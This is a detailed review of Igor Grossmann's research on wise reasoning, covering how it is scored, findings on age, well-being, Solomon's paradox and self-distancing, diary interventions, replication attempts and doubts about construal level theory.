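# Igor Grossmann's research on wise reasoning: how it is measured, what improves it, and the proposal for wise machines

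## Defining and scoring wise reasoning, from 2010

Igor Grossmann is a psychologist who directs the Wisdom and Culture Lab at the University of Waterloo in Canada. He has studied wise reasoning since his doctoral work at the University of Michigan. In his definition, people reason wisely about a difficult situation when they are intellectually humble, recognize uncertainty and change, consider different perspectives and look for compromise.

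Wise reasoning is hard to measure because most disputes between people, unlike the questions on an intelligence test, have no answer key. *Wisdom in Context* (Grossmann, 2017) reprints one of Grossmann's test items, a letter to an advice column about a woman who ordered an expensive headstone for her parents without asking her two brothers and now wants them to pay their share. Sensible people could disagree about what the brothers should do, so a psychologist has to score the advice on something other than correctness. Others had already made several proposals for what to score by the time Grossmann started.

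### Earlier models

Paul Baltes and his colleagues in Berlin treated wisdom as expert knowledge about the conduct and understanding of life. Their participants read a short problem, such as a friend phoning to say he wants to kill himself, and thought aloud about what to do. Trained raters scored the transcripts on seven-point scales for knowledge about life and for habits of thought such as recognizing that people have different values. Robert Sternberg's balance theory puts more emphasis on a person's aims. It describes a wise person as someone who, guided by positive ethical values, balances their own interests against those of other people and the wider community, over both the short and long term.

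The cheapest method is to ask people how wise they are. Monika Ardelt's questionnaire, for instance, asks respondents whether they always try to look at all sides of a problem. In his dissertation, Grossmann (2012), in *Getting Wisdom*, pointed out an awkwardness here: a high score might come from a wise person or from someone with little self-insight. (Socrates, who thought the oracle at Delphi had overrated him, would presumably have done badly.)

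Grossmann also criticized the Berlin work. It gave participants problems only a sentence or two long, which left little to reason about, and most of the participants were well educated. He still had participants think aloud and raters score their responses, but he wrote longer stories and had only habits of thought scored, not how much a person knows.

### The components

Grossmann and Brienza (2018), in *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership*, work through another advice-column letter. A woman writes that her husband insists on showing political news clips to visiting friends. She finds it embarrassing, thinks the friends are too polite to object, and asks how to make him stop.

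Intellectual humility means recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge, and the wife might start by admitting that she doesn't really know why he does it. Recognizing uncertainty and change would mean remembering that he gets like this around elections, and that he has behaved differently before and may do so again. Perspective-taking means considering how the other people involved see the situation, so she would think about him and also about the guests, who may be bored or may be enjoying themselves. Searching for compromise would mean looking for an arrangement that both he and the guests could accept, perhaps ten minutes of clips before dinner and none after.

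None of this determines what she should do. Grossmann and Brienza contrast wise reasoning with a clever but self-focused approach, in which she collects every past instance of her husband's annoying behaviour and argues the case against him, which might win her the argument but damage the marriage.

The early studies divided wise reasoning more finely, into six dimensions. They treated expecting change and being able to imagine several outcomes as separate dimensions, and included an interest in seeing the conflict resolved.

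### Age, intelligence and well-being

Grossmann first used the scheme to test the old belief that people grow wiser with age. His group published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (2010), and his dissertation describes the procedure. The researchers picked households at random from the phone book of Washtenaw County, Michigan, which includes the university town of Ann Arbor and working-class Ypsilanti. They recruited 247 adults in three age bands, from 25 to over 90. Each participant read three newspaper-style stories about made-up conflicts in places none of them knew well. In one, set in Tajikistan, locals wanted Kyrgyz immigrants to abandon their customs. An interviewer asked what would happen next, and why. Raters who knew neither the hypothesis nor the participants' ages then scored the transcripts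 from 1 to 3 on each dimension.

Older participants scored higher on all six dimensions. The standardized coefficient linking age to the overall score was .51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Within a year, about 200 of the same people returned to read three real advice-column letters about siblings, friends and spouses. The coefficient fell to .21, and two of the dimensions (recognizing the limits of knowledge and looking for a resolution) showed no reliable age difference. Across both rounds, the average age was 65 in the top-scoring fifth and 45 among everyone else. Older participants did worse on tests of mental speed and working memory, as older people usually do. Age still predicted wise reasoning after Grossmann controlled for intelligence, education and social class.

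To check whether the scheme reflected only his own taste, Grossmann showed 141 wisdom researchers and professionals four answers to one of the stories, two that had scored high and two that had scored low, and asked them to rank the answers by wisdom. The experts preferred the high-scoring answers for five of the six stories, all but the quarrel between spouses. He had recruited them from a research network devoted to defining wisdom, so they were hardly neutral, but their rankings show that the scheme isn't idiosyncratic.

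Richard Nisbett, the study's senior author and Grossmann's doctoral supervisor, told HealthDay (2010) that there was now "some evidence" that older people are wiser. But the study compared people of different ages at one point in time, so the gap could reflect their generation as much as their age. The gap may also vary by culture. When Grossmann repeated the interviews with 186 people in Tokyo, younger Japanese reasoned more wisely than younger Americans, while the older groups scored about the same. The stories in the interviews were also all about other people's problems. *Aging and wisdom*, a review of research on age and decision making, describes a later experiment by Grossmann and Ethan Kross in which older Americans had no advantage in reasoning about personal conflicts.

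*A route to well-being* (2013) also used data from the Michigan participants, and tested whether wise reasoning and intelligence were associated with a better life. Participants rated their satisfaction with life, reported how they had felt during ten ordinary events of the past two days, listed the people who supported them and the people who annoyed them, and answered questions about brooding. According to the dissertation's figures, wiser reasoners brooded less (a coefficient of .33), had fewer negative feelings (.26) and better relationships (.25), and were somewhat more satisfied with life (.17), but they did not have more positive feelings. Intelligence scores were almost unrelated to these measures, except that people with higher verbal ability had fewer positive feelings. Health, income, education and occupation together explained 10% of the variation in brooding, and adding wise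 reasoning raised that to 20%.

Grossmann also searched death records five years later. Wiser reasoners were more likely to be alive, but the link was statistically clear only after he controlled for health and social class, so it deserves less weight than the other findings.

These correlations are modest, and causation could run the other way, because a contented person may find it easier to be fair-minded. They also depend on the measure. *Looking Beyond Linear*, a later paper on wisdom and well-being, notes that another interview-based measure, which asks people about their own strengths and weaknesses as a friend, had zero correlation with well-being.

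### Scoring by raters

The coding scheme has changed a little over the years. A well-documented version comes from Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021), in *Training for Wisdom*, an experiment on whether keeping a diary in the third person improves wise reasoning. Participants came to the laboratory, recalled their most recent social conflict or irritating encounter, and reconstructed it in detail. They reflected on it for at least 30 seconds and then wrote a paragraph or more about the thoughts that came to mind. Two raters, who knew neither the hypothesis nor which kind of diary the writer had kept, read each text and gave it a level from 1 to 5 on each of five themes:

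- Level 1: the theme does not appear.
- Level 2: it appears once, without depth.
- Level 3: it appears several times, never in depth.
- Level 4: it appears at least once, and the writer develops one instance in depth.
- Level 5: it appears several times, and the writer develops two or more instances in depth.

Here is an invented reflection, written for illustration:

> My sister told our parents I'd forgotten Dad's birthday before I'd had a chance to ring him. I was furious. I don't know what they had said to her that morning, and she may have thought she was covering for me. She has been looking after both of them since spring, she sleeps badly, and in her eyes I'm the one who turns up twice a year and gets all the thanks. It might be easier between us once they've moved. I want this settled before Christmas.

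A rater might score it like this:

| Theme | Evidence in the text | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Doesn't know what the parents had said | 2 |
| Recognition of a world in flux | Things may be easier after the move | 2 |
| Other people's perspectives | Two mentions of the sister's view, one of them developed | 4 |
| Search for a compromise | None | 1 |
| Consideration of conflict resolution | Wants it settled before Christmas | 2 |

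The rater gives credit for raising a consideration and for developing it. The score does not depend on whether the sister really sleeps badly or whether the writer ever phones her.

The two raters agreed closely (above 0.84 for every theme on a statistic that runs from 0 to 1) and settled their remaining differences by discussion. Levels 3 and 5 each made up less than 1.3% of scores, so in practice the scale had three steps: absent, mentioned and developed. Having so few steps makes agreement easier to reach.

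Consistency over time was lower. Participants wrote about a conflict in two sessions, one before and one after four weeks of diary-keeping, and their scores correlated at .48. Stable differences between people accounted for only 23% of the variation. Grossmann and colleagues consider this normal for a measure of how someone behaves on one occasion, and point to similar figures for extraversion. The average score of a large group is therefore much more reliable than one person's score from a single paragraph, which is a poor basis for calling anyone wise.

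### The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale

Raters need training and hours of reading, which keeps samples small, and different stories have tended to need different codebooks. Brienza, Kung and colleagues, including Grossmann, wanted a measure that was as easy to use as a questionnaire but didn't encourage people to boast. In *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance* (2018), they introduced the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, which never asks people how wise they are in general.

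A respondent first picks a specific conflict from the past few months, with a friend or a workmate. Questions such as "Where were you at the time?" help them reconstruct the episode, including what they thought and felt. They then rate statements about what they did during the conflict, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The pool of statements included "Looked for any extraordinary circumstances before forming my opinion" for intellectual humility, "Looked for different solutions as the situation evolved" for change, "Tried my best to find a way to accommodate both of us" for compromise, and "Made an effort to take the other person's perspective". The researchers started with 46 statements and kept 21, which fall under five headings. The scale differs from the raters' five headings in that it merges compromise with resolution and adds a heading for looking at the conflict as an outsider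 would.

In all, 4,463 people took part, 3,195 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 968 as Waterloo students and 300 through a British recruitment site. When 290 people filled in the scale again at least two years later, their two sets of scores correlated at .48, the same correlation as for the raters' scores over a few weeks.

To check whether self-flattery affected scores on the new scale, about 700 participants also took tests of impression management (shading one's answers to look good), self-deception, one-sided explanation of other people's behaviour, and the "bias blind spot" (seeing more bias in others than in oneself). Scores on the new scale appeared independent of all four, unlike scores on the general wisdom questionnaires. Brienza and colleagues also rewrote their own statements as general self-descriptions and gave them to 501 students, to check that any difference came from asking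 about a concrete event and not from the choice of statements. Scores on the new scale also tracked how evenly people balanced cooperation against self-protection, while scores on the older questionnaires did not.

That removes one known source of error, but others remain. Respondents are still recalling, weeks or months later, how fair-minded they were in a quarrel, and the statements make it fairly obvious which answer is admirable. Early on, the researchers also dropped every negatively worded statement because people were responding to the wording more than to the content, so someone who agrees with everything gets the highest score. Still, the two methods can produce similar results. In *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, Brienza and Grossmann (2017) found lower wise reasoning among people of higher social class in both self-reports and observers' ratings.

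### Is it wisdom?

A fraudster could score well on most of the themes, though nobody would call him wise. While planning his next approach to a widow, he might admit to himself that he doesn't know how much she has told her son, expect her mood to change after the funeral, think hard about how the offer will look to her, and settle on terms that both of them can accept.

Several earlier theorists would object on these grounds. Sternberg's definition includes ethical values, and he wrote that "information processing in and of itself is not wise or unwise"; what matters is whether the solution fits its context. Baltes would object that Grossmann's scheme leaves out knowledge. Ardelt (2023) draws on a 1980 study by Vivian Clayton and James Birren, in which people's judgments of which words belong with "wise" fell into three groups: one about knowledge and experience, one about reflection, and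 one containing words like empathetic, peaceful and gentle. Grossmann's scheme has no theme for the third group. It also doesn't measure action, so a person could score well for a balanced paragraph about a sister and still ignore her calls.

Grossmann and Brienza concede most of this, and say that their findings do not cover wisdom as a whole. They deliberately limited their definition to reasoning, both to allow a like-for-like comparison with intelligence and because most models of wisdom agree on its cognitive parts. Ordinary usage partly supports this choice. In the University of Waterloo's *People seen as wise share these characteristics, according to a new study*, Grossmann says that people associate wisdom more with reflection than with moral and emotional qualities, and that those qualities cannot make up for a lack of reflection. The reply is fair as long as researchers keep to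 the narrow claim, but the statement that "older people are wiser" goes beyond it.

By 2020 Grossmann had moved some way towards his critics. With Ardelt and eight other researchers he proposed a "common wisdom model" in two parts. The first is perspectival metacognition, which means monitoring and managing one's own thinking so as to coordinate several viewpoints on a situation. The second is moral aspirations, such as balancing one's own interests against a common good, and the fraudster fails on this part. Whether empathy is part of wisdom or separate from it is still unsettled, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Measurement has also lagged behind the definition. The 2021 diary paper cites the common model in support of its five themes, but none of the five covers the writer's aims.

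A similar problem affects intellectual humility taken by itself. In *Developing intellectual humility*, Musholt et al. (2026) distinguish two ways of understanding it. Many philosophers regard it as a virtue between arrogance and diffidence, shown in the right amount, at the right time and for the right reasons, which makes it good by definition. Psychologists can instead treat it as a descriptive trait, like extraversion, and then test whether it is beneficial. Musholt and colleagues accept both uses but want researchers to say which one they mean.

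Grossmann and Brienza write of "intellectual virtues", but the raters' scheme is descriptive, since more humility always earns a higher level. That suits the 2013 study, because if the scheme measured a virtue rather than a trait, a link to a good life would be partly true by definition instead of a finding. But raters cannot use the scheme to identify too much humility. Musholt and colleagues give the example of an expert who has to communicate with authority and would be wrong to dwell on doubts. Knowing when to stop doubting takes what Aristotle called practical wisdom, and counting humble remarks cannot show whether a person has it.

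## Solomon's paradox and the self-distancing experiments, 2012 to 2021

Grossmann's interviews in Michigan and Tokyo were about strangers' conflicts. People find it easier to be fair-minded about a conflict in Tajikistan than about one in their own marriage, and while still a doctoral student he began to test whether they could consider their own conflicts with the same detachment. He worked with Ethan Kross, a University of Michigan psychologist who was studying self-distancing. Self-distancing means thinking about one's own situation as an observer would, for example by using one's own name and third-person pronouns.

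### The recession and the election

Kross and Grossmann published their first two experiments as *Boosting wisdom* (2012), and Grossmann's dissertation gives the details. The first experiment, during a recession, involved 57 Michigan students and recent graduates who had failed to find a job. Each drew a card to choose a topic, but every card in the deck was about the recession and unemployment. They then told an interviewer how they thought the recession would affect their careers. In the self-immersed condition, 27 participants imagined events unfolding in front of their own eyes, while the other 30 imagined them as a distant observer would.

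Raters scored only two parts of wise reasoning, intellectual humility and recognition of change. The distanced group scored higher on both, with a partial eta squared of .11 for humility and .12 for change. Partial eta squared is the share of variation an effect explains after other effects in the analysis are set aside, so the instruction accounted for roughly a ninth of the remaining differences between people. The two groups felt equally gloomy afterwards, so a better mood can't explain the result.

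In the three weeks before the 2008 presidential election, Kross and Grossmann recruited 54 students with strong political views, 47 of them liberal and seven conservative. The students picked two issues they cared about and described how each would develop over four years if the other side's candidate won. The self-immersed group spoke as Americans living in the United States, and the distanced group as Icelandic citizens living in Iceland. The effects were larger this time, at .18 for recognition of change and .19 for humility.

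These figures are hard to interpret. An Icelander has good reason to be unsure where American health policy is heading, so a student who plays the part well will express doubt even if the distance has not improved their thinking. This objection applies less to the first experiment, because its participants were still talking about their own careers.

Kross and Grossmann also reported effects on attitudes and behaviour. After the interview, distanced students held their political views a little less strongly (.09). Eight of 25 signed up for a bipartisan discussion group, against three of 29 in the self-immersed condition. The behavioural claim rests on these eleven sign-ups, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .059). Students who reasoned more wisely were more likely to sign up, but their views softened no more than other students' did.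 In the University of Michigan's *Cultivating wisdom* (2011), Kross suggested that people "may not need to go to great lengths to reason wisely", and the experiments do show that a one-line instruction can change what people say in an interview.

### Other people's problems and one's own

King Solomon's subjects travelled a long way for his judgment, yet he made decisions in his own life that helped to ruin his kingdom. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, named a more general pattern after him: people reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. (They add a modern Solomon, the New York judge Sol Wachtler, who wrote landmark opinions on spousal abuse and later went to prison for harassing his former mistress.)

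The participants in Study 1 were 104 Michigan students who were in a relationship. A computer assigned 51 of them to imagine that their partner had admitted to having sex with one of their close friends, and the other 53 to imagine the same thing happening to their best friend. Everyone then thought for a few minutes about how the relationship would develop.

This time the students gave ratings themselves, instead of raters scoring an interview. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how important it was to have more information about the circumstances, how important it was to look for a compromise, and how much they had considered the other people's perspectives. They also listed the outcomes they could foresee, about three on average, and judges counted them. Grossmann and Kross combined the four measures into one score, expressed in standard deviations from the sample average.

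Students who thought about a friend averaged 0.49, compared with −0.51 for those who thought about themselves. The effect (partial eta squared = .25) was very large for such a small change of scenario.

Some of the gap may come from the questions. People know less about a friend's relationship than about their own, so they have better reason to want more information about it. Anyone thinking about a friend's troubles is also considering another person's perspective, which counts toward the score on the third question. A student could therefore score higher in the friend condition without being more humble or fair-minded.

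Study 2 tested one explanation for the gap, that people reason better about a friend's problem because they are more distant from it. If so, stepping back from their own problem should help them too. Another 120 students imagined the same infidelity in one of four conditions. Those in the immersed conditions used "I" and "me" as much as possible, even when taking the friend's perspective. Those in the distanced conditions used a name and third-person pronouns. The average scores below come from Frank and MacDonald (2018), who reanalysed the data.

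| Condition | Unfaithful partner | Question to ask oneself | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-immersed | One's own | Why am I feeling this way? | −0.58 |
| Self-distanced | One's own | Why is she (or he) feeling this way? | 0.15 |
| Other-immersed | The friend's | Why am I feeling this way? | 0.20 |
| Other-distanced | The friend's | Why is she (or he) feeling this way? | 0.35 |

The self-immersed group differed noticeably from the other three, which were fairly close together. Changing the pronouns made a clear difference for students thinking about themselves (p = .007) but almost none for students thinking about a friend.

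For Study 3, Grossmann and Kross recruited outside the university, paying 469 American adults on a crowdsourcing site 50 cents each to take part. Of these, 267 were aged 20 to 40 and 202 were aged 60 to 80. They replaced the infidelity scenario with a betrayal involving friends or family, which they thought would mean more to older people. They also left out Asian Americans because earlier work suggested that some Asian groups habitually self-distance. The result may therefore not extend to Asian Americans.

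The next table gives partial eta squared for Grossmann and Kross's planned comparisons. "Other's problem" combines the two conditions about someone else's problem.

| Comparison | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Other's problem against self-immersed | .12 (p < .001) | .05 (p < .001) |
| Self-distanced against self-immersed | .06 (p = .007) | .015 (p = .009) |
| Other-distanced against other-immersed | .003 (not significant) | .018 (p = .004) |
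| Other's problem against self-distanced | .004 (not significant) | .007 (p = .071) |

Solomon's paradox and the benefit of self-distancing both appeared again, but the effects were smaller. In this larger and more varied sample, self-distancing accounted for 1.5% of the variation, a quarter of what it accounted for among the students. One reason may be that the instruction to self-distance didn't fully work. When the self-distanced adults wrote down their thoughts, they showed only a trend towards using more third-person pronouns than the self-immersed group.

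This time, self-distancing also helped people who were thinking about someone else, but only the younger adults. Grossmann and Kross suggest that younger people's friendships are looser, so the instruction added to an existing distance. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it needs a separate test.

Age was unrelated to wise reasoning in Study 3. Its correlation with the score was −.02 for one's own problem and −.002 for someone else's, although older people had done better in the 2010 interviews about strangers. Grossmann and Kross think that long experience teaches people how quarrels usually go, but that they ignore this knowledge once they have the details of a case involving someone close to them. That is plausible, but the different measures may also explain part of the contrast, since raters scored transcripts in 2010 and participants mostly rated themselves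 in 2014.

### Does distancing eliminate the gap?

In their subtitle, Grossmann and Kross claim that self-distancing "eliminates" the difference between reasoning about oneself and about others. Their rule was to call the gap eliminated if the self-distanced group did not differ significantly from the people thinking about someone else, and reduced if a smaller gap remained.

A small study can pass the rule just because it is small. Study 2 compared 26 self-distanced students with 58 who were thinking about a friend. With groups of that size, a difference has to reach nearly half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. The original gap, between self-immersed students and the friend conditions, was about 0.85 standard deviations, so about half of it could have remained without being significant. The observed gap was much smaller, a little over 0.1, which is encouraging but doesn't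 rule out a larger true gap.

In Study 3, which had nearly four times as many participants, the remaining gap came close to significance. Grossmann and Kross accurately describe the gap as reduced "to the level of marginal significance".

They then pooled the students, the younger adults and the older adults. The estimated difference between the self-distanced group and the people thinking about others was d = 0.15 (in standard deviations), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.98 to 1.28. They took this to mean that the two groups were "statistically indistinguishable". But the interval is compatible with no gap and also with one about as large as Solomon's paradox in Study 1. It is far too wide to show that the groups were practically equal, which would require deciding beforehand how small a difference would be negligible and then showing that the whole interval falls inside that range.

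"Reduces" is the better word, and Grossmann and Kross use it in their discussion. The stronger claim still reached the public. In the University of Michigan's *How to give ourselves advice as good as we give others*, Kross says people who self-distance can reason "as wisely" about their own problems as about other people's.

### The missing certainty

All three studies used imagined events. A student who calmly weighs up an imaginary affair may not do so after discovering a real one, and Grossmann and Kross called for tests in daily life. Most of the score also came from people's ratings of how important something seemed or how much they had considered it, and it is easier to say that a compromise is important than to think of one. Only the count of possible outcomes didn't depend on people's descriptions of their own thinking.

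Studies 2 and 3 included a more direct question about intellectual humility. At the end, participants rated how certain they were of their earlier answers, and more certainty meant a lower humility score. In Study 2, this item correlated only weakly (.17) with the other humility question, about wanting more information, but Grossmann and Kross averaged the two. In Study 3, the correlation was .04, the certainty item was also unrelated or slightly negatively related to the questions on compromise and perspectives, and they dropped it.

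They disclosed this, and researchers often drop an item that doesn't fit with the rest of a scale. The dropped item may also have been a poor one, because someone can be quite certain that they need more information. Still, recognizing the limits of one's knowledge should be related to how sure one is. Without the item, the humility part of the Study 3 score rested on one question, whether more context would be useful, to which a very confident person could easily say yes.

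### Third-person diaries

The diary experiments that Grossmann and colleagues published in 2021 avoided several of these problems. Participants wrote about conflicts from their own lives, and raters scored the texts on the five themes described earlier. The experiments also had a more ambitious aim, which was to test whether people who had practiced self-distancing would apply it to a new conflict without being told which pronouns to use.

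The researchers invited 290 people, mostly students, to a first laboratory session, and 149 of them chose to go on to the diary phase. Each evening for four weeks, they reported on the day's social events. If there had been several, the program picked one, giving priority to unpleasant events. The control group described their thoughts in the first person, while the distanced group used the third person, so someone called Chris would write "Chris thinks" and "Chris feels". Participants skipped the exercise on days without a suitable event and completed it about nine times on average over the month.

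A week after the diaries ended, participants wrote about a recent conflict. Wise reasoning had risen in the distanced group (r = .117, where 0 means no effect) and had barely changed in the control group (r = .019). The difference between these changes was statistically significant (p = .007) but small (r = .084).

The two groups' final scores, however, did not differ significantly (p = .320). The distanced group had started slightly lower and finished slightly higher, but neither difference was significant. Some of its improvement could therefore be regression to the mean, the tendency of low first scores to be followed by scores closer to the average.

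Drop-out makes the result even less certain. People who volunteer for a month of diary-keeping are probably keener on self-reflection than the 141 who did not go on. Among those who started, 20 of the 77 in the distanced group missed the last session, compared with nine of the 72 controls. If the people who got little out of the third-person exercise were the most likely to leave, the exercise would seem more effective than it was. Grossmann and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for missing data, but such models can only adjust for what the researchers measured.

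The researchers publicly registered their predictions after data collection had begun, but before anyone had coded the texts or run the analysis. This is less strict than registering before the first participant arrives, but it still rules out the most worrying possibility, that they chose the hypothesis to fit the results.

The second experiment was larger and shorter, with 406 participants who each kept a diary for a week. They were recruited through Mechanical Turk in the United States and Canada and brought the total for the two experiments to 555. Drop-out was low and similar across conditions. In addition to the first-person control group, a second control group received no instructions about pronouns. Its results were close to those of the first-person group, which suggests that people write in the first person by default and that the instruction to do so had not held that group back.

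This time the distanced group finished ahead of both control groups (p = .045 and r = .080 for each comparison). But all three groups improved. The change was r = .186 in the distanced group, .102 with first-person diaries and .089 with no instructions. Keeping any kind of diary may help, or people may do better when they retake the same test. The researchers can't separate these explanations because every group kept a diary.

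The two experiments disagree about which parts of wise reasoning respond:

| Theme | Month-long diary | Week-long diary |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Rose only with third-person diaries | Rose with third- and first-person diaries |
| Recognition of change | No reliable rise | Rose only with third-person diaries |
| Other people's perspectives | Rose only with third-person diaries | Rose in all three groups |
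| Search for compromise | No reliable rise | Rose only with third-person diaries |
| Conflict resolution | Rose only with third-person diaries | Rose in all three groups |

Recognition of change is the odd case, because it improved with self-distancing in both 2012 experiments but not after a month of practice. Grossmann and colleagues point out that the second experiment tested people online, a day after the last diary entry instead of a week, and that they wrote less. Those differences might explain the pattern, but with effects this small, so might chance.

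The researchers expected third-person diaries to improve wise reasoning by widening people's attention beyond themselves. They measured this by how often participants wrote "we" and "us" rather than "I" and "me". In the month-long study the balance shifted towards "we", but the shift accounted for only about 14% of the gain in wise reasoning, and the rest is still unexplained.

In the week-long study, the habit of writing in the third person partly carried over into the final texts, which could have revealed the writers' conditions to the raters. The raters didn't know the hypothesis, which reduces the risk of bias. The month-long study did not have this problem because nobody used the third person in the laboratory.

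Grossmann and colleagues call the effects small to moderate and say that independent replication is needed before they can be confident in them. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Training to Wisely Navigate Social Conflicts*, Grossmann describes "incremental shifts", which fits the results better than "eliminates", the word used in 2014. No participant in either diary experiment wrote about a friend's conflict, so the experiments test self-distancing but don't measure how large Solomon's paradox is in real conflicts.

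## Replications and doubts about a single trait, 2016 to 2026

Most of the evidence on self-distancing and Solomon's paradox up to 2021 came from Grossmann and his collaborators. They and other researchers have since asked four separate questions: whether the published numbers are right, whether Solomon's paradox appears in new samples, whether psychological distance works the way theory predicts, and whether a wise reasoning score measures one thing or several.

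### Recomputing the 2014 results

In 2018 Frank and MacDonald tried to reproduce the published figures for Study 2 of the 2014 paper, in which students imagined infidelity under four conditions, from the study's data. At first they couldn't rebuild the wise reasoning score, because it combined answers to seven questions and they could identify only six in the file. The paper also reported 120 participants, but five of them had no score.

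One of the original authors explained both the missing item and the five missing students. The item was the number of outcomes that students could foresee, and it had an unhelpful label. Three of the five students had left that question blank and two had typed nonsense. The analysis dropped all five instead of using their other answers, and the author wrote, "I guess I screwed up." The published comparisons therefore cover 115 students.

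With that settled, Frank and MacDonald exactly reproduced the published result for the main comparison, between self-immersed students and those thinking about a friend. Their results for the other two comparisons, including the benefit of self-distancing, did not match the published ones when they used the programming language R. A colleague who ran the original authors' code in SPSS, a statistics program, obtained all the published values. Frank and MacDonald never found out why the two programs gave different results, but they judged that the paper's conclusions were unaffected.

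This check was almost certainly part of a larger audit by Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (2021), *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*. Frank and MacDonald are among the audit's authors, and they labelled the 2014 paper with the same kind of code. The team chose 25 articles from the journal *Psychological Science* whose data were public and usable, and tried to recompute 789 values. They succeeded fully for nine articles without help and for six more after the original authors explained something. In the other ten, at least one value was still off by 10% or more. None of the errors seemed to change a conclusion, and the usual cause was a vague description of the analysis.

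The 2014 paper's problems were ordinary by that standard. But recomputation shows only that the arithmetic was right for those 115 students, and another 115 might have behaved differently.

### New samples

Three later papers compare people's views of their own conflicts and of their friends' conflicts, using real conflicts instead of an imaginary affair. *The Wisdom in Virtue* (Huynh, Oakes and colleagues, 2017) came from Grossmann's own department at Waterloo, though he was not an author. *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) and *Awe and Wise Reasoning* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) came from Nanjing Normal University in China, and Wang was an author of both.

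The studies used much the same procedure. Participants thought of a close relationship that was going badly, either their own or a friend's, and described the problem. In most studies they also imagined it getting worse. They then rated about 20 strategies, such as considering whether a compromise was possible, usually from 1 (very useless) to 5 (very useful). The last column below gives the gap in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages.

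| Study | Participants | Friend's conflict | Own conflict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huynh and colleagues, Study 1 | 267 students in Canada | 3.99 | 3.70 | 0.45 |
| Huynh and colleagues, Study 2 | 356 American adults | 3.85 | 3.79 | 0.07 |
| Xu and colleagues | 399 adults on Mechanical Turk | 3.73 | 3.50 | 0.36 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Study 1 | 239 Americans | 3.74 | 3.58 | 0.22 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Study 1 | 230 Chinese | 3.97 | 3.92 | 0.11 |
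| Cheng and colleagues, Study 2 | 189 Americans | 3.80 | 3.55 | 0.30 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Study 2 | 189 Chinese | 4.03 | 4.00 | 0.06 |

The American and Canadian gaps are all in the same direction, but they are much smaller than the gap of a full standard deviation in the first experiment of 2014. They also measure something slightly different, since a person can rate perspective-taking as very useful in a quarrel with a sister without doing it.

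Study 2 by Huynh and colleagues, the only one of these studies with a preregistered design and analysis plan, found the smallest North American gap. Every participant rated both conflicts, which makes a small difference easier to detect, but the gap still missed statistical significance (p = .099). Everyone rated their own conflict first, so a change in how people answered the second time could have hidden part of the gap or added to it. Only intellectual humility and taking an outsider's view showed a reliable difference.

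Huynh and colleagues mainly studied virtue. In their first study, people who cared most about ideals and about contributing to others rated the strategies as equally useful for both kinds of conflict. The researchers originally reported that their second study confirmed this (p = .032), but later published a correction because they had analysed the wrong version of the scores (corrected p = .067).

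Xu and colleagues found a gap on all five parts of the scale. The gap was just as large when they left out the items about other people's perspectives and an outsider's view, so the perspective-taking that a friend's problem already involves does not fully explain it.

Cheng and colleagues found the gap among Americans but not among Chinese participants. They had predicted this, reasoning that a close friend's troubles feel more like one's own in China. But a significant result in only one country doesn't establish a difference between the two. When they tested for that difference directly in their first study, it was not significant (p = .33), and in the second they analysed the effect of trait awe separately for each country. The Americans were also more than ten years older on average, and the scale did not work quite the same way in both countries.

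Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023), in *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, pooled 20 comparisons from six earlier studies and estimated the gap at 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.42. Smaller samples gave larger gaps (0.48, against 0.22 in larger ones). That pattern often appears when small studies that find little or no effect go unpublished, but Lin and colleagues had too few studies to test for this. Two of the six were unpublished dissertations, which slightly reduces the concern. Four of the six came from Wang's university or had Wang as an author, so the pooled estimate rests on few independent laboratories. The abstract misprints the confidence interval as 0.828 to 0.852, which doesn't include the estimate.

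Together, these results make 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations a reasonable guess for the gap among American adults. No independent team appears to have published a preregistered direct replication of the 2014 experiments, with the same scenario and instructions about pronouns. Huynh, Xu, Cheng and their colleagues found support for Solomon's paradox but did not ask anyone to self-distance. The experimental evidence for self-distancing as a remedy still comes mainly from Grossmann, Kross and their collaborators.

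### Does distance work by making people think abstractly?

One popular explanation for both findings is construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, which holds that people think about distant things in broad, abstract terms and about near things in concrete detail. An event can be distant because it is far off in time or space, is unlikely, or happens to someone else. A woman whose husband forgot to collect the children may dwell on the 40 minutes they spent in the rain. If a friend's husband had done it, she might instead notice that the couple are tired and have stopped talking to each other. If the theory is right, self-distancing helps by giving her that broader view of her own situation.

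Construal level theory has done badly in recent tests. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, a 2025 talk at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reported on 20 published studies that researchers had picked at random and rerun with samples two and a half times as large, 6,513 people in all. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average correlation was below .10.

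Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested the theory's central claim with 11,775 participants in 78 laboratories. Participants chose between two descriptions of an everyday action. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" (concrete) or "securing the house" (abstract). The theory predicts more abstract choices in the distant condition, which would give a positive effect.

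| Distance | Near condition | Distant condition | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.08 |
| Space | A new flat near one's own city | A new flat in a faraway city | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | A friend will probably move house | A friend probably won't | 0.03 |
| Social | A stranger similar to oneself | A stranger unlike oneself | −0.27 |

The first two tests repeated famous experiments that had reported effects of 0.92 and 0.55. Only the effect of time was reliably in the predicted direction, and it was less than a tenth of its original size. The social result was the opposite of the prediction because the abstract descriptions also sounded nicer, and people chose nicer descriptions for someone similar to themselves. Once Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect was practically zero (0.006). They used only one questionnaire, the most widely used in the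 field, which covers only some of what the theory means by abstraction.

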